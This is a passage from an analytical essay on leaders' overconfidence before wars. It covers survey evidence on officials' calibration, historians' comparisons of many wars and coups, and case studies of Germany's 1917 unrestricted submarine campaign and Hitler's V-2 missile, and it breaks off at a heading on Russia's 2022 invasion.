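Confidence that rises only after leaders decide to go to war cannot explain that decision, but Johnson and Tierney argue that confidence can rise earlier, once leaders believe that war is imminent, even if no one has ordered it yet. A settlement is still possible at that point, and overconfidence could prevent it. A council that has come to believe war is coming may reject an offer it would have accepted a week earlier.

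It is hard to establish when a leader switched frames of mind. Gollwitzer's participants entered each one on instruction, but a real cabinet may waver for a month, and its ministers may decide on different days. A historian who dates the switch by the first sign of overconfidence will always find that overconfidence followed it. A proper test of the theory would have to date the decision from one set of documents and the leaders' estimates from another.

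The theory implies that bad results from trials of an untested weapon may change a ruler's mind while he is still weighing his options, but that he is more likely to find a reason to dismiss them once he has committed himself.

### Two thousand officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO and partner countries and collected 63,130 judgments from them. Unlike the participants in the earlier experiments, these were people who advise governments on war. They were students at military colleges in Canada, the United States and Europe, which officers normally attend on reaching the rank of colonel. About three-quarters were serving officers and the rest were civilians. More than 90% of the students in most classes took part, which limits self-selection.

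Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when officials claimed complete certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

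Friedman scored accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 or 0. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, and lower scores are better. If such statements are true 57% of the time, the average score is

0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354.

A person who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, which is worse, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% every time. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty worsened their scores more than their knowledge improved them. Making every answer less certain would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials.

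For comparison, Friedman used answers from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to predict world events.

| Stated probability | How often true: officials | How often true: Good Judgment Project | How often true: Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

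The Good Judgment Project asked different, possibly easier questions, so its better figures do not show that officials are more overconfident than the public. The online workers are a fairer comparison because they took the same survey as one class at the US National War College. They were about as overconfident as the officials, so a career in national security evidently does little to reduce overconfidence.

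The officials also leaned toward believing whatever statement they were reading. Friedman tested this by reversing questions at random, so that some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

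This resembles mutual optimism, since two governments that each ask "Will we win?" are asking opposite versions of the same question. But a total of 110% is only 10 points too high. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize's value for each side, as in the first bargaining example, that excess would halve the range of deals both sides prefer to war, but would not by itself cause one. The finding also suggests that a ruler with a new weapon could check for overconfidence by asking one group of engineers how likely it is to work and another how likely it is to fail. If the answers add up to much more than 100%, at least one group's estimate is too high.

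Brief training improved officials' scores. Before the survey, Friedman randomly assigned some officials to read a page saying that earlier classes had been overconfident and that nearly all would have scored better with less certainty. They spent about two minutes on it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not read it, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. But even the trained officials did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. They also took the survey immediately after the warning, so nobody knows whether they would have remembered it a month later or when a minister was pressing them for an answer.

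The survey's 63,130 judgments concern only a few hundred questions, so if many of those had surprising answers, nearly everyone would look overconfident. Friedman found much the same pattern in almost any subset of the questions, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation. A more serious limitation is that officials answered dozens of questions quickly and with nothing at stake. Friedman accepts that the results measure their intuitions rather than the work they do at their desks.

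### Why some analysts are too cautious

Researchers have sometimes found the opposite error in intelligence analysts' work. David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East analysts of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found that the analysts were systematically underconfident. Events they considered likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often.

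Friedman reports that other studies of intelligence have had mixed results. Nicholas Miller looked at 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons in American National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal assessments that US agencies agree on. The early judgments were quite overconfident, and later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner analysed 99 forecasts by American analysts, who were overconfident about some subjects and underconfident about others.

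Friedman's own evidence is inconsistent with three possible explanations for the difference between his results and the Canadian ones. Officials who answered in words were overconfident too, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false, so being unused to giving percentages does not explain their overconfidence. The Canadians were predicting the future while Friedman mostly asked about facts, but his smaller set of some 2,500 forecasts showed even more overconfidence than the factual questions. Soldiers and civilians performed about equally well in the survey, so greater boldness among soldiers does not explain the difference either.

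The way the analysts worked is a more plausible explanation. An intelligence analyst writes about a region she has followed for years and can take time over a forecast. She or her office also signs it, and a confident error is likely to embarrass her more than a needless hedge. An official filling in a survey has a few seconds to answer and no reputation to protect. If this is right, institutions can suppress overconfidence and even make people underconfident. Miller's finding that judgments improved over time is consistent with this, though better evidence about nuclear programmes could have had the same effect.

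The difficulty of the questions may matter as much. If forecasts follow the pattern of Moore and Healy's quizzes, people will be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. An analyst who often predicts that a government will still be in power in six months will usually be right, so she will look underconfident if she calls it only "likely". Friedman's officials were asked about subjects from oil exports to Venezuelan refugees, and no one official could have known more than a few of them well.

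The present data can't separate these explanations. That would require a study in which the same analysts answered Friedman's survey and also had their official forecasts scored, ideally on questions of equal difficulty. If they were overconfident in the survey but cautious at work, the way they work would explain their caution there.

Predicting how an untested weapon will perform is hard, like the questions in Friedman's survey, because there is no record of similar cases to learn from. The people who know most about the weapon are also often those who built it or will command it, and they may lose their budget if they are cautious. Canadian analysts had no comparable reason to want any particular forecast to come true.

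### From students and officials to heads of government

No experiment has tested whether heads of government are more likely to start a war when randomly given a new weapon. Any conclusion about leaders from these studies therefore depends on a guess about how closely they resemble the participants.

Friedman's comparison with the online workers supports part of that guess. If colonels and members of the public are about equally overconfident when they answer the same questions, studies of ordinary people probably reveal something about the intuitions of colonels. Presidents and kings differ more from ordinary people, but their judgment is not obviously better. Many of them reached office by taking risks that succeeded, and some control the careers, or the lives, of anyone who might correct them. If the effect of power is real, it could be much stronger in rulers than in students who spend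 a few minutes in a laboratory recalling a time when they had power.

A ruler, however, has weeks to consider a war, and staff whose job is to find flaws in a plan. Whether these help depends on how he uses them. Friedman points out that group discussion can reduce individual errors but can also magnify them, particularly when the members already agree. He also notes that senior officials in the George W. Bush administration did little systematic work on the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and relied on an intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards. The officials could have used the careful methods of an intelligence office on this question, the most important one, but did not.

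The size of the error is harder to generalize than its direction. Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% judgment as closer to 60%. A leader who would attack only with at least a 75% chance of success would therefore attack on the first figure but not on the second. But the correction is based on quick answers to a survey, and applying it to the Canadian analysts' forecasts would have made good judgments worse. Before discounting an adviser's estimate, the leader would need to know how accurate that adviser's earlier estimates had been, and most governments have never kept such a record.

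None of these studies measured whether people overestimate the loyalty of those who serve them. The closest evidence is the finding that managers feel they control more than they do, but it comes from outcomes that nobody in the experiment could influence. Rulers do influence whether their armies obey, through pay, promotion and fear, so any mistake would be about how much control they have.

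## Comparisons across many wars and coup attempts

Historians can compare leaders' confidence across many wars by reading what rulers and their ministers said before the fighting began. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey published the best-known survey of this kind, *The Causes of War*, in 1973, and updated it in 2025 to cover the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Lehmann, in *The Paradoxes of War*, quotes Blainey's conclusion that most nations entered wars with "an unjustified degree of optimism". Usually the leaders on both sides expected to win. In other wars, according to Blainey's publisher, Simon & Schuster, one side expected to win and the other expected at least to avoid defeat.

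In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera surveyed thirty wars and made a stronger claim, that at least some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740. In 1740 Austria's government assumed that a few soldiers could contain the inexperienced Prussians, who then defeated Austria. In 1792 a Prussian leader told officers not to buy too many horses, because France's "army of lawyers" would soon be annihilated. In 1939 the Soviet army warned the advance units invading Finland not to cross the Swedish border by mistake, but the Finns stopped them close to where they had started.

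In 1740 and 1792, leaders underrated an enemy army that was untried. Van Evera's examples include many leaders who underrated an opponent's forces but hardly any who went to war relying on a new weapon of their own. He also describes mistakes about the enemy's will to fight, which are errors about coercive effect. For example, Britain's high commissioner in South Africa thought in 1899 that "a slap in the face" would make the Boers give way. None of these examples concerns whether a ruler's own soldiers would obey him.

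Some of the evidence for overconfidence is weak. The Kaiser promised in August 1914 that his soldiers would be home before the leaves fell, but he was addressing departing troops and had reason to sound cheerful. Van Evera also counts Japan in 1941 as a case of overconfidence, although he writes that its leaders saw some chance of victory but were not confident of it. They may have been gambling rather than overconfident.

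### How often optimism came before peace

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 crises ended in war, and that leaders were too optimistic before 95 of those wars. If they were also too optimistic in 855 of the 900 peaceful crises, optimism was equally common in both groups and was unrelated to war. If they were too optimistic in only 180 of the peaceful crises, then 35% of the crises with optimistic leaders ended in war, compared with less than 1% of the others. A survey of only the 100 wars would find optimism in 95% of them in both cases.

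Van Evera acknowledges that he did not systematically measure optimism in peacetime. He judges from his general reading of history that it was much rarer then, and that governments at peace more often overrate their opponents. His examples include three British panics about naval strength between 1847 and 1861, and American fears in the 1950s of falling behind the Soviet Union in bombers and missiles. But these are famous errors too, and historians would have little reason to notice a government that overrated its army for ten years and never had to use it. Crises that ended without war would also be a better comparison than peacetime in general, since leaders who aren't thinking of fighting have less reason to estimate their chances.

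In a review also titled *Causes of War*, Stam (2001) noted that Van Evera tested only three of his five main hypotheses and left the one on false optimism untested. Van Evera knew the standard advice that theories of war should also be tested on cases of peace, but said he had never found such rules useful.

In *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a commentary for the Singapore international studies school RSIS, Johnson offers a second explanation, besides the Rubicon theory, of why governments are anxious in peacetime but confident on the eve of war. He argues that people give bad news more weight than good news when they judge others and their surroundings, but hold positive illusions about themselves. A government can therefore exaggerate the threat from a rival and still be overconfident about dealing with it. This does not quite fit Van Evera's examples. Americans who feared a missile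 gap were underrating their own forces relative to the Soviet ones.

Blainey found that decisive victories tend to bring longer periods of peace, as after 1815 and 1945. This is some indirect evidence that wars begin when two governments disagree about who is stronger, because a crushing defeat settles the question. But a crushing defeat also destroys the loser's army, so peace could last just as long even if optimism played no part in starting wars.

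He also concluded that trouble at home makes leaders less optimistic and less likely to choose war, and he rejected the popular idea that rulers often start wars to distract their subjects. This counts against gambling for resurrection as a common cause of war, though it may still explain particular cases.

Even a clear link between optimism and war would not show which caused the other. Mann points out in *Explaining the Irrationality of War* that governments usually decide on war amid rising tension, when angry or panicky behaviour is more likely than calm calculation. A ruler might decide on war in anger and become optimistic afterwards, as the racetrack bettors did after placing their bets.

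### Two wars and two crises

In his doctoral thesis, *Who dares wins*, Johnson (2004) tried to supply the missing peaceful cases. As in his book, he compared the outbreak of war in 1914 and the Vietnam War with the Munich and Cuban missile crises. He checked whether leaders overrated their own side, underrated the enemy or neglected intelligence, and whether both sides were optimistic. He found weaker illusions in the two crises and attributed much of the difference to open debate and constitutional limits on leaders.

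With only four cases, the pattern could be luck. If strong illusions occurred at random in two of the four, those two would be the wars one time in six.

The cases also differ in ways that matter in Fearon's bargaining model. Munich ended peacefully because Britain and France gave in to Hitler's demand for part of Czechoslovakia. For such a deal, only one side has to be pessimistic. If Hitler had put his chance of winning at 80% and his opponents had put theirs at 30%, the two estimates would have added up to 1.1, low enough for a deal in the model's first example, no matter how inflated Hitler's estimate was.

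In Cuba the difference was nuclear weapons. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100, but that war would do 80 worth of damage to each side instead of 10. A deal is then possible if the two estimates of winning add up to no more than 2.6, which is always true because two probabilities can't add up to more than 2. Kennedy and Khrushchev could each have felt certain of winning and still have preferred a settlement, provided both understood how destructive the war would be. So the peaceful outcome is weak evidence that their confidence was low. Johnson's documents may show that it was, but the comparison can't separate the effect of lower confidence from the effect of expecting a much more terrible war.

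### How often attackers and plotters succeed

Counting successes avoids having to infer what leaders believed. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam did this for wars between 1816 and 1987 in *Democracies at War* (2002). Democracies won 93% of the wars they started, dictatorships about 60%, and governments between the two 58%.

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne compiled the standard list of coup attempts in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They counted open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the head of government, and called an attempt successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. Of 457 attempts, 227 succeeded, just under half. Coups since 2010 are unlikely to have changed that share much, because even fifty further attempts, all successful, would raise it only to 55%.

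Half of all plotters failed, and many of them went to prison or to their deaths. That does not show that they were overconfident. A plotter who weighs his chances sensibly should act when

chance of success > loss from failure ÷ (gain from success + loss from failure).

If a plotter values taking power at 100 and failure at -100, he should act when his chance of success is above 50%. If he values failure at only -50, perhaps because he could flee abroad, the threshold falls to 33%. An officer who expects arrest whatever he does has little to lose, so he is gambling for resurrection and should act even on a very small chance. Plotters like these could judge their odds perfectly and still fail half the time.

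The same record could also come from plotters who were all 90% sure of success. They would be badly overconfident, but nobody could tell from the number of failures.

There is also reason to expect a success rate somewhere in the middle, because officers seldom attempt a coup that looks hopeless, and a ruler who sees that a coup would easily succeed has strong reason to dismiss or pay off the officers first. Many of the remaining attempts will therefore have had outcomes that were hard to predict.

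High success rates are also hard to interpret. Democracies may have won 93% of the wars they started because their leaders judged the odds well, or because those leaders passed up wars they had a 70% chance of winning. A dictator who risks less by losing can reasonably accept worse odds than an elected leader. The gap between 93% and 60% could therefore reflect differences in armies, information and the odds leaders required before going to war, as well as in overconfidence.

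Coup attempts provide the most evidence about disobedience, since all 457 came from people inside the state that the ruler was supposed to control. But an attempt does not prove that the ruler had trusted the wrong people, because he may have known that his officers were dangerous and had no safer ones to appoint. Finding out what rulers and plotters believed requires histories of individual coups.

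### Secret allies

Statisticians cannot interview past leaders, but some have found ways to infer what those leaders believed. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub (2016), in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, used secret alliances to do this. A state with a secret ally knows that it is stronger than it looks, but its opponent does not.

Suppose two states each have a strength of 50, and each has a secret ally with a strength of 25. Each counts its own side as 75 and its opponent as 50. If the chance of winning equals a side's share of total strength, each puts its own chance at 75 ÷ 125, or 60%. The two estimates add up to 120%, though neither government has reasoned badly.

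Bas and Schub made this kind of calculation for many pairs of states. They measured strength with a standard index of national capabilities, identified secret alliances from a dataset of treaties, and compared the results with a record of militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They adjusted for distance, relative power, type of government and existing alliances.

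*Causes of War* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) reports that mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7% to 4.3%. In another calculation, raising the sum of the two states' estimates from 0.8 to 1.3 increased the likelihood from 2.6% to 3.1%. If the first increase was causal, more than a third of the conflicts between mutually optimistic states would not have happened without the optimism. But optimism was far from enough to cause a conflict by itself. In both calculations, more than 95% of the optimistic pairs stayed out of conflict, presumably because most pairs of states had nothing worth fighting over.

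States that expect a fight have more reason to look for secret allies. Some of the link could therefore exist because approaching conflict leads states to form secret alliances, and the controls might not remove this effect. The data could also understate the link, because alliances that stayed secret are missing and some optimistic pairs would therefore look ordinary.

Whatever its size, the effect concerns hidden information rather than overconfidence. A secret weapon could have the same effect as a secret ally if its owner knows it works. But the owner of an untested weapon is also guessing whether it works, and Bas and Schub did not study that situation.

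### Leaders who have served but not fought

Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam looked more closely at leaders' psychology by studying their careers. Their 2014 paper, *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, covers the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004. The leaders most likely to start militarized disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the military without seeing combat.

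One interpretation is that leaders who had military training but never fought learned what an army is supposed to do, but not how often it fails to do it. They would trust their forces more than leaders who have seen an attack fail.

*Misperception*, a chapter of an online textbook, includes a simple test of this idea on similar data, covering 13,872 years in office between 1875 and 2010. Compared with leaders who had never served in the military, those who had served without seeing combat had 69% higher odds of starting a dispute in a given year, and those who had seen combat had 54% higher odds. If a leader with no military service had a 10% chance of starting a dispute in a year, one who had served without combat would have about a 16% chance, and a combat veteran about 15%.

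The gap of one percentage point is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, and the chapter's author calls the difference "not profound". In this test, military service mattered much more than the lack of combat. But the model controlled only for the time since the last dispute, not for the type of government or the country's situation. These omissions could hide an effect of combat or create the apparent effect of service, since countries with dangerous neighbours train more soldiers and have more disputes.

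Horowitz and Stam's study accounts for more of the factors that could mislead a simple comparison, so their result deserves more weight than the textbook's. But neither analysis measured confidence, and men who choose a military career and never fight may differ from other leaders in ambition or views on the use of force. A direct test would compare the odds of winning that each kind of leader gave privately before a war.

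### Bad news under personalist rule

A ruler's beliefs about his forces also depend on what his subordinates tell him. In a personalist regime, where power rests with one person rather than a party or a group of officers, subordinates have good reason to hold back bad news. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Jessica Weeks (2012) compared how often different kinds of dictatorship started conflicts. Civilian regimes whose insiders could hold the leader to account were no more belligerent overall than democracies, but personalist regimes were. Weeks attributed the difference partly to the lack of anyone able to remove a reckless leader and partly to the violent careers that bring such men to power. Poor information may also contribute, but her comparison cannot separate its effect from those of the other two factors.

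Fear is one reason rulers get poor information. Another is that a ruler may choose less able advisers on purpose, as Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) argue in *Dictators and their Viziers*. An able adviser can tell a strong plot from a weak one, and so knows when betraying the ruler is worthwhile.

Suppose plotters approach a minister, and 30% of plots are strong enough to succeed. His payoff is 100 for joining a successful plot, −100 for joining a failed one, and 0 for staying loyal. If he can't tell strong plots from weak ones, he expects 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40 from joining, so he always stays loyal. If he can, he joins the strong ones and betrays his ruler 30% of the time. A ruler who fears being overthrown may therefore prefer a less perceptive minister, but that minister is probably also worse at judging whether a new missile works or a rival army will fight.

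Bad information makes a ruler overconfident only if he trusts it more than he should. Suppose he thinks a new weapon has a 50% chance of working. Honest engineers would report success 90% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so a good report from them should raise his estimate to 82%. Frightened engineers would report success every time if it works and 90% of the time if it doesn't, so a good report from them should raise it only to 53%. A ruler who knows his engineers are frightened will remain unsure, but one who treats their report as honest will put the chance at 82% when it should be 53%.

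Flattery is therefore most dangerous to a ruler who doesn't realise how much his subordinates fear him. He can check reports about a weapon by watching it fire, but reports about obedience are harder to verify. When officers can be killed for a disloyal remark, loyal and disloyal ones will both profess loyalty, so the ruler learns almost nothing from what they say.

*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) applies these ideas to new weapons, including those that use AI. McDermott argues that personalist leaders surround themselves with loyalists instead of competent technical experts, and that few subordinates dare to challenge them. These leaders also reached power by trusting their instincts, so they have learned to keep doing so. New technology makes this worse, because people know little about its limits and enthusiasts can promote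 its benefits before anyone has found its faults.

The argument is plausible, but McDermott presents no new data comparing leaders. She cites the diamond wargame, which she helped to run, as evidence that overconfident players attacked more often, but that evidence was very weak. Some of her best examples come from a democracy, the United States. Promoters of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, played down its problems before crashes that killed more than sixty people. President Jimmy Carter held decisive meetings on the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran when he knew his secretary of state, who opposed it, was out of town.

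Large organizations of many kinds may suppress bad news. Van Evera's 2018 lecture notes, *What Were They Thinking?*, include the hypothesis that organizations deter or destroy their own units for evaluating performance. If so, personalist rule may worsen a fault that elected governments also have.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows how hard it is to separate the effect of flattery from other causes of a ruler's errors. McDermott writes that Vladimir Putin expected the war to be over in three days. His advisers' fear of him could explain that mistake. But American officials, who had no reason to fear Putin, made much the same one. McDermott notes that the American administration badly underestimated Ukraine's will to fight, and Johnson observes that many outsiders expected a quick Russian victory.

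## Case histories of rulers who relied on unproven weapons

For some decisions, the forecasts, objections and minutes survive. These can show what a ruler believed when he gave the order, which counts of wars and coups cannot. Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare is among the best documented, because a committee of the new German parliament investigated it after the war and published many of the files in 1920.

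### Germany's submarine campaign of 1917

By the end of 1916 Germany was holding its ground on land, but its enemies had more people and more factories, and the British navy was keeping food and raw materials out of German ports. Submarines gave Germany a way to blockade Britain in return. Under the laws of war, a submarine had to stop an unarmed merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. The submarine had to surface to do this, and a ship with hidden guns could then destroy it. Germany had agreed in May 1916 to follow these rules to avoid a break with the United States. Unrestricted warfare meant dropping them and sinking every ship near Britain, including neutral ones, without warning.

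German crews had been sinking merchant ships with submarines for about two years, so they mostly knew what the weapon could do. But nobody had tested whether it could make an industrial country sue for peace.

Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the Admiralty Staff, was sure that it could. He set out his case in a secret memorandum to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the army's chief of staff, which survives as Holtzendorff (1916), *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare (December 22, 1916)*. He estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. Submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month, and fear would keep away two-fifths of the 3 million tons of neutral ships, or another 1.2 million tons. After five months Britain would have lost

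(5 × 600,000 + 1,200,000) ÷ 10,750,000 = 39%

of its supply shipping. If the submarines kept to the existing rules they would sink about 400,000 tons a month, and the loss would be only about 18%.

Holtzendorff had no comparable calculation to show that the predicted shipping losses would make Britain surrender. He wrote that Britain could not tolerate such a loss because it lacked the officials to run a rationing system and its people had not learned to accept one. He expected panic to follow and lead to surrender.

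A banker, two grain merchants and an economics professor did most of the work on the memorandum, according to Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*. They drew on British newspapers, trade journals and shipping registers, and calculated that Britain had less than thirteen weeks' supply of wheat. They also expected its coal mines to run short of Scandinavian timber for pit props. These statistics made the forecast look precise, but they covered only what Britain would lack, not how its government would respond.

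Holtzendorff accepted that the campaign might bring the United States into the war. He thought few American soldiers could cross the Atlantic in time, because there would be too few ships to carry them. He expected that Britain would make peace before 1 August and that the United States would probably join the peace.

### Helfferich's objections and the meeting at Pless

Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor and a former head of the treasury, attacked both steps of the forecast. Gay's *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* reprints the account from his memoir alongside those of other men involved. He wrote it after Germany's defeat, when he had good reason to stress his doubts, but Herwig confirms from the official record that Helfferich challenged the navy's figures in August, October and December 1916.

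In October Helfferich told a parliamentary committee that even if the submarines cut Britain's civilian shipping from 12 million tons to 8 million, nobody could be certain that Britain would stop fighting. Before the war, Germany had carried on a large foreign trade with little more than 5 million tons of shipping. The British could also call on ships in military use and learn to ration food as the Germans had. He doubted that submarines could keep an American army out of Europe, since the Allies were already supplying some 400,000 men in Greece despite the submarines in the Mediterranean. If the campaign failed, he warned, Germany would be "lost for centuries".

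On the night of 8 January 1917 Helfferich reread the navy's full memorandum, and the next morning he telegraphed his criticisms to the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. He pointed out that no one could say what percentage of lost shipping would make Britain give up. He also argued that if the United States entered the war, it would treat feeding Britain as its own concern. A 10% cut in American grain consumption would free 1.7 million tons, about three months' supply for Britain. Unrestricted warfare might therefore leave the British with more bread than restricted warfare would. Helfferich asked only for a delay of a few weeks, during which British grain stocks would fall further anyway.

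The telegram made no difference because military leaders had already agreed on the campaign on 8 January, and had decided to seek a new chancellor if Bethmann would not cooperate. A note to the US Navy's edition of Holtzendorff (1916) quotes Hindenburg as saying that day, "The situation cannot get any worse."

Bethmann reached the army's headquarters at Pless, in Silesia, on the morning of 9 January and found that the Kaiser had sided with the generals. The formal meeting that evening took about half an hour. By his own account, Bethmann said that nobody could prove the campaign would succeed or fail, but that he could not advise the Kaiser to overrule his military advisers. In his memoir he called both launching the campaign and doing without it an "experiment". He sounds more hopeful in the minutes, which, according to Herwig, record that he called the submarines Germany's "last card" and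 thought their chances good.

The parliamentary committee concluded that everyone at the meeting understood that the decision would mean war with the United States. The decision also ended any real hope that President Woodrow Wilson could arrange a peace, an effort the German government had encouraged.

### Why Britain held out

The campaign began on 1 February 1917. Herwig's figures allow a direct comparison with the navy's forecast.

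| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average tonnage sunk per month, first four months | 600,000 | 629,862 |
| Average tonnage sunk per month, next two months | 500,000 | 506,069 |
| Britain asks for peace | By 1 August 1917 | Never |

Over six months the submarines sank about 3.5 million tons, or 4% more than the navy had promised.

Britain adapted in ways that the German navy's experts had ruled out. The government set up a food production department and rationed some goods. Bakers saved about thirteen weeks' worth of wheat flour by mixing in other grains. County officials could force farmers to plough up grassland, and farmers ploughed about a million more acres in 1917. The government delayed building houses so that the mines could have the timber. It also requisitioned foreign ships and gave grain priority over less urgent cargoes. Herwig notes that four ships a day could carry all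 the grain Britain needed, which the German navy's calculations of total tonnage obscured.

From the summer of 1917, merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys with naval escorts. Of the 95,000 ships that crossed in convoy, only 393 were lost to submarines and other causes, although Holtzendorff's staff had dismissed convoys as easy targets. American credit, grain and shipping also helped the Allies, much as Helfferich had predicted.

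Herwig also blames a lack of submarines. Germany had 111 when the campaign began, and on average only about 32 were on patrol around Britain and in the Atlantic in 1917. A prewar naval study had estimated that at least 222 were needed. A larger fleet might have done better, but the shortage doesn't explain why Holtzendorff's forecast failed, because the boats he had sank as much shipping as he said they would.

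Holtzendorff's belief was at least plausible, however. In April 1917 Admiral John Jellicoe, the head of the British navy, told a visiting American admiral that Germany would win unless the losses stopped, and that he could see no way to stop them. If the man responsible for defending British shipping could think this, a German admiral might reasonably have hoped for the same result. But the evidence didn't support Holtzendorff's guarantee of it. Helfferich had shown him several ways Britain might hold out, and Holtzendorff needed a good answer to all of them to justify near-certainty.

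### Was Germany desperate?

Gambling for resurrection explains part of the decision. Holtzendorff expected a long war to exhaust everyone and ruin Germany, and Bethmann believed Germany's position would worsen with time. Suppose Germany's leaders valued victory at 100, defeat at 0, and the likely result of continuing without the campaign at 20. They should then have launched it if they thought it had more than a 20% chance of success, even if they did not believe the navy's guarantee.

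But they may have been wrong about the alternative. In March 1917, about six weeks after the campaign began, revolution brought down the Russian monarchy, and Russia soon dropped out of the war. If Germany had waited, it might have faced Britain and France with no Russian army in the east and no American army on the way. If its leaders had valued that prospect at 50, they would have needed a 50% chance of success. According to Bethmann, General Erich Ludendorff, Hindenburg's deputy, later suggested that he would have decided differently had he known what was about to happen in Russia. Bethmann and Ludendorff had both known a revolution was possible, but neither could say when it would come.

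A ruler can underrate his prospects without a weapon as well as overrate the weapon itself. Germany's restricted submarine campaign was already sinking more than 400,000 tons of shipping a month without bringing the United States into the war. Unrestricted warfare added roughly 200,000 tons a month and whatever panic the new policy caused, but it meant war with the United States. Hindenburg was wrong that things couldn't get worse, and no forecast of sinkings could have revealed his error.

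Whatever else the Kaiser misjudged, he was right about the submarine crews. They obeyed, even though about half of the men in the service died.

### Hitler and the V-2

The German army's V-2, the first ballistic missile to enter service, was much less familiar than the submarine. Its engine burned for about a minute, and then it coasted to its target. It carried a ton of explosive and arrived faster than sound, so nobody could shoot it down.

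In *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, Neufeld checked the usual story about Adolf Hitler and the V-2 missile against wartime documents and rejected most of it. In that story, Hitler distrusted the missile until July 1943, when its developers showed him a film of a successful launch, and his doubts delayed it until it was too late to matter. The story comes largely from the memoirs of General Walter Dornberger, who ran the programme.

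Hitler was unenthusiastic about the rocket programme at first. He watched an engine test in March 1939 without much interest, and that November he cut the programme's steel by two-thirds because the army was short of ammunition. He also asked why anyone should build a factory for a missile that had never flown, which Neufeld thinks was a perfectly good question.

By August 1941 Hitler had changed his mind. Dornberger and Wernher von Braun, the chief engineer, visited his headquarters, showed him a propaganda film and described a future missile that could reach America. Although the V-2 had still not flown, Hitler declared that the missile would revolutionise warfare throughout the world, and said Germany should fire hundreds of thousands a year. Planners soon worked out that building that many would take up the country's entire capacity for building aircraft.

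The tests that followed gave reason for caution. The first missile intended for flight blew up on the ground in March 1942, and the first two launches, in June and August, failed. Hitler doubted that the guidance system would ever work. On 3 October the third missile flew 190 kilometres, and within three months he had approved mass production. Many of the missiles launched that winter failed, but the failures no longer seemed to count against the programme.

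One success in three launches is little evidence of how reliable a missile is. Someone who began by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely should have put the chance of the next launch succeeding at (1 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 40%. At those odds, it makes sense to keep testing a missile before building factories for it.

Some of Hitler's optimism came from people with an interest in encouraging it. Kloeppel writes in *The Military Utility of German Rocketry During World War II* (1997) that Dornberger played up the programme's successes and played down its delays. Dornberger agreed to deadlines that Neufeld calls unrealistic, because they helped him keep the programme alive. He also warned of a missile race with the United States, without good evidence that the Americans had a comparable programme. In his memoirs he left out the 1941 meeting and claimed that he was worried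 when Hitler called the V-2 decisive in 1943, but Neufeld found that Dornberger himself had called it "perhaps decisive" in 1939.

The V-2 was inaccurate and unreliable. Dornberger's original specification required half of the missiles to land within about half a mile of a target 200 miles away, and they never came close to that accuracy. During training launches in Poland in the winter of 1943–44, they tended to break up as they fell back through the atmosphere. Launches against Paris and London did not begin until September 1944, and even then many missiles failed in flight or exploded in open country.

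The second error was overestimating the missiles' power to coerce, which would have been an error even if every missile had worked. Neufeld reports in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* that the army fired about 3,000 V-2s. Together they carried about 3,000 tons of explosive, while British bombers dropped more than 4,800 tons on Dortmund on a single day in March 1945. Dornberger had argued since 1941 that the missiles would break British morale, but years of much heavier bombing had not made either the British or the Germans surrender.

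Germany spent about two billion marks on the V-2 programme, or some 670,000 marks for each missile it fired. Thousands of concentration camp prisoners died in the underground factory that built the missiles. Neufeld concludes that the V-2 had no strategic effect and that it came too early rather than too late, since it lacked accurate guidance and a nuclear warhead. He estimates that Hitler's changes of mind delayed it by only a few months.

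Hitler first became enthusiastic about the missile in August 1941, when German armies were advancing quickly through the Soviet Union and their leaders expected to win soon. That success seems to have encouraged his early belief in the missile, while desperation seems to explain his heavy spending on it later. The production order came in December 1942, when the Soviet army had surrounded a German one at Stalingrad. Hitler also wanted revenge for the bombing of German cities and had few other ways to get it.

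### Russia's modernised army in 2022

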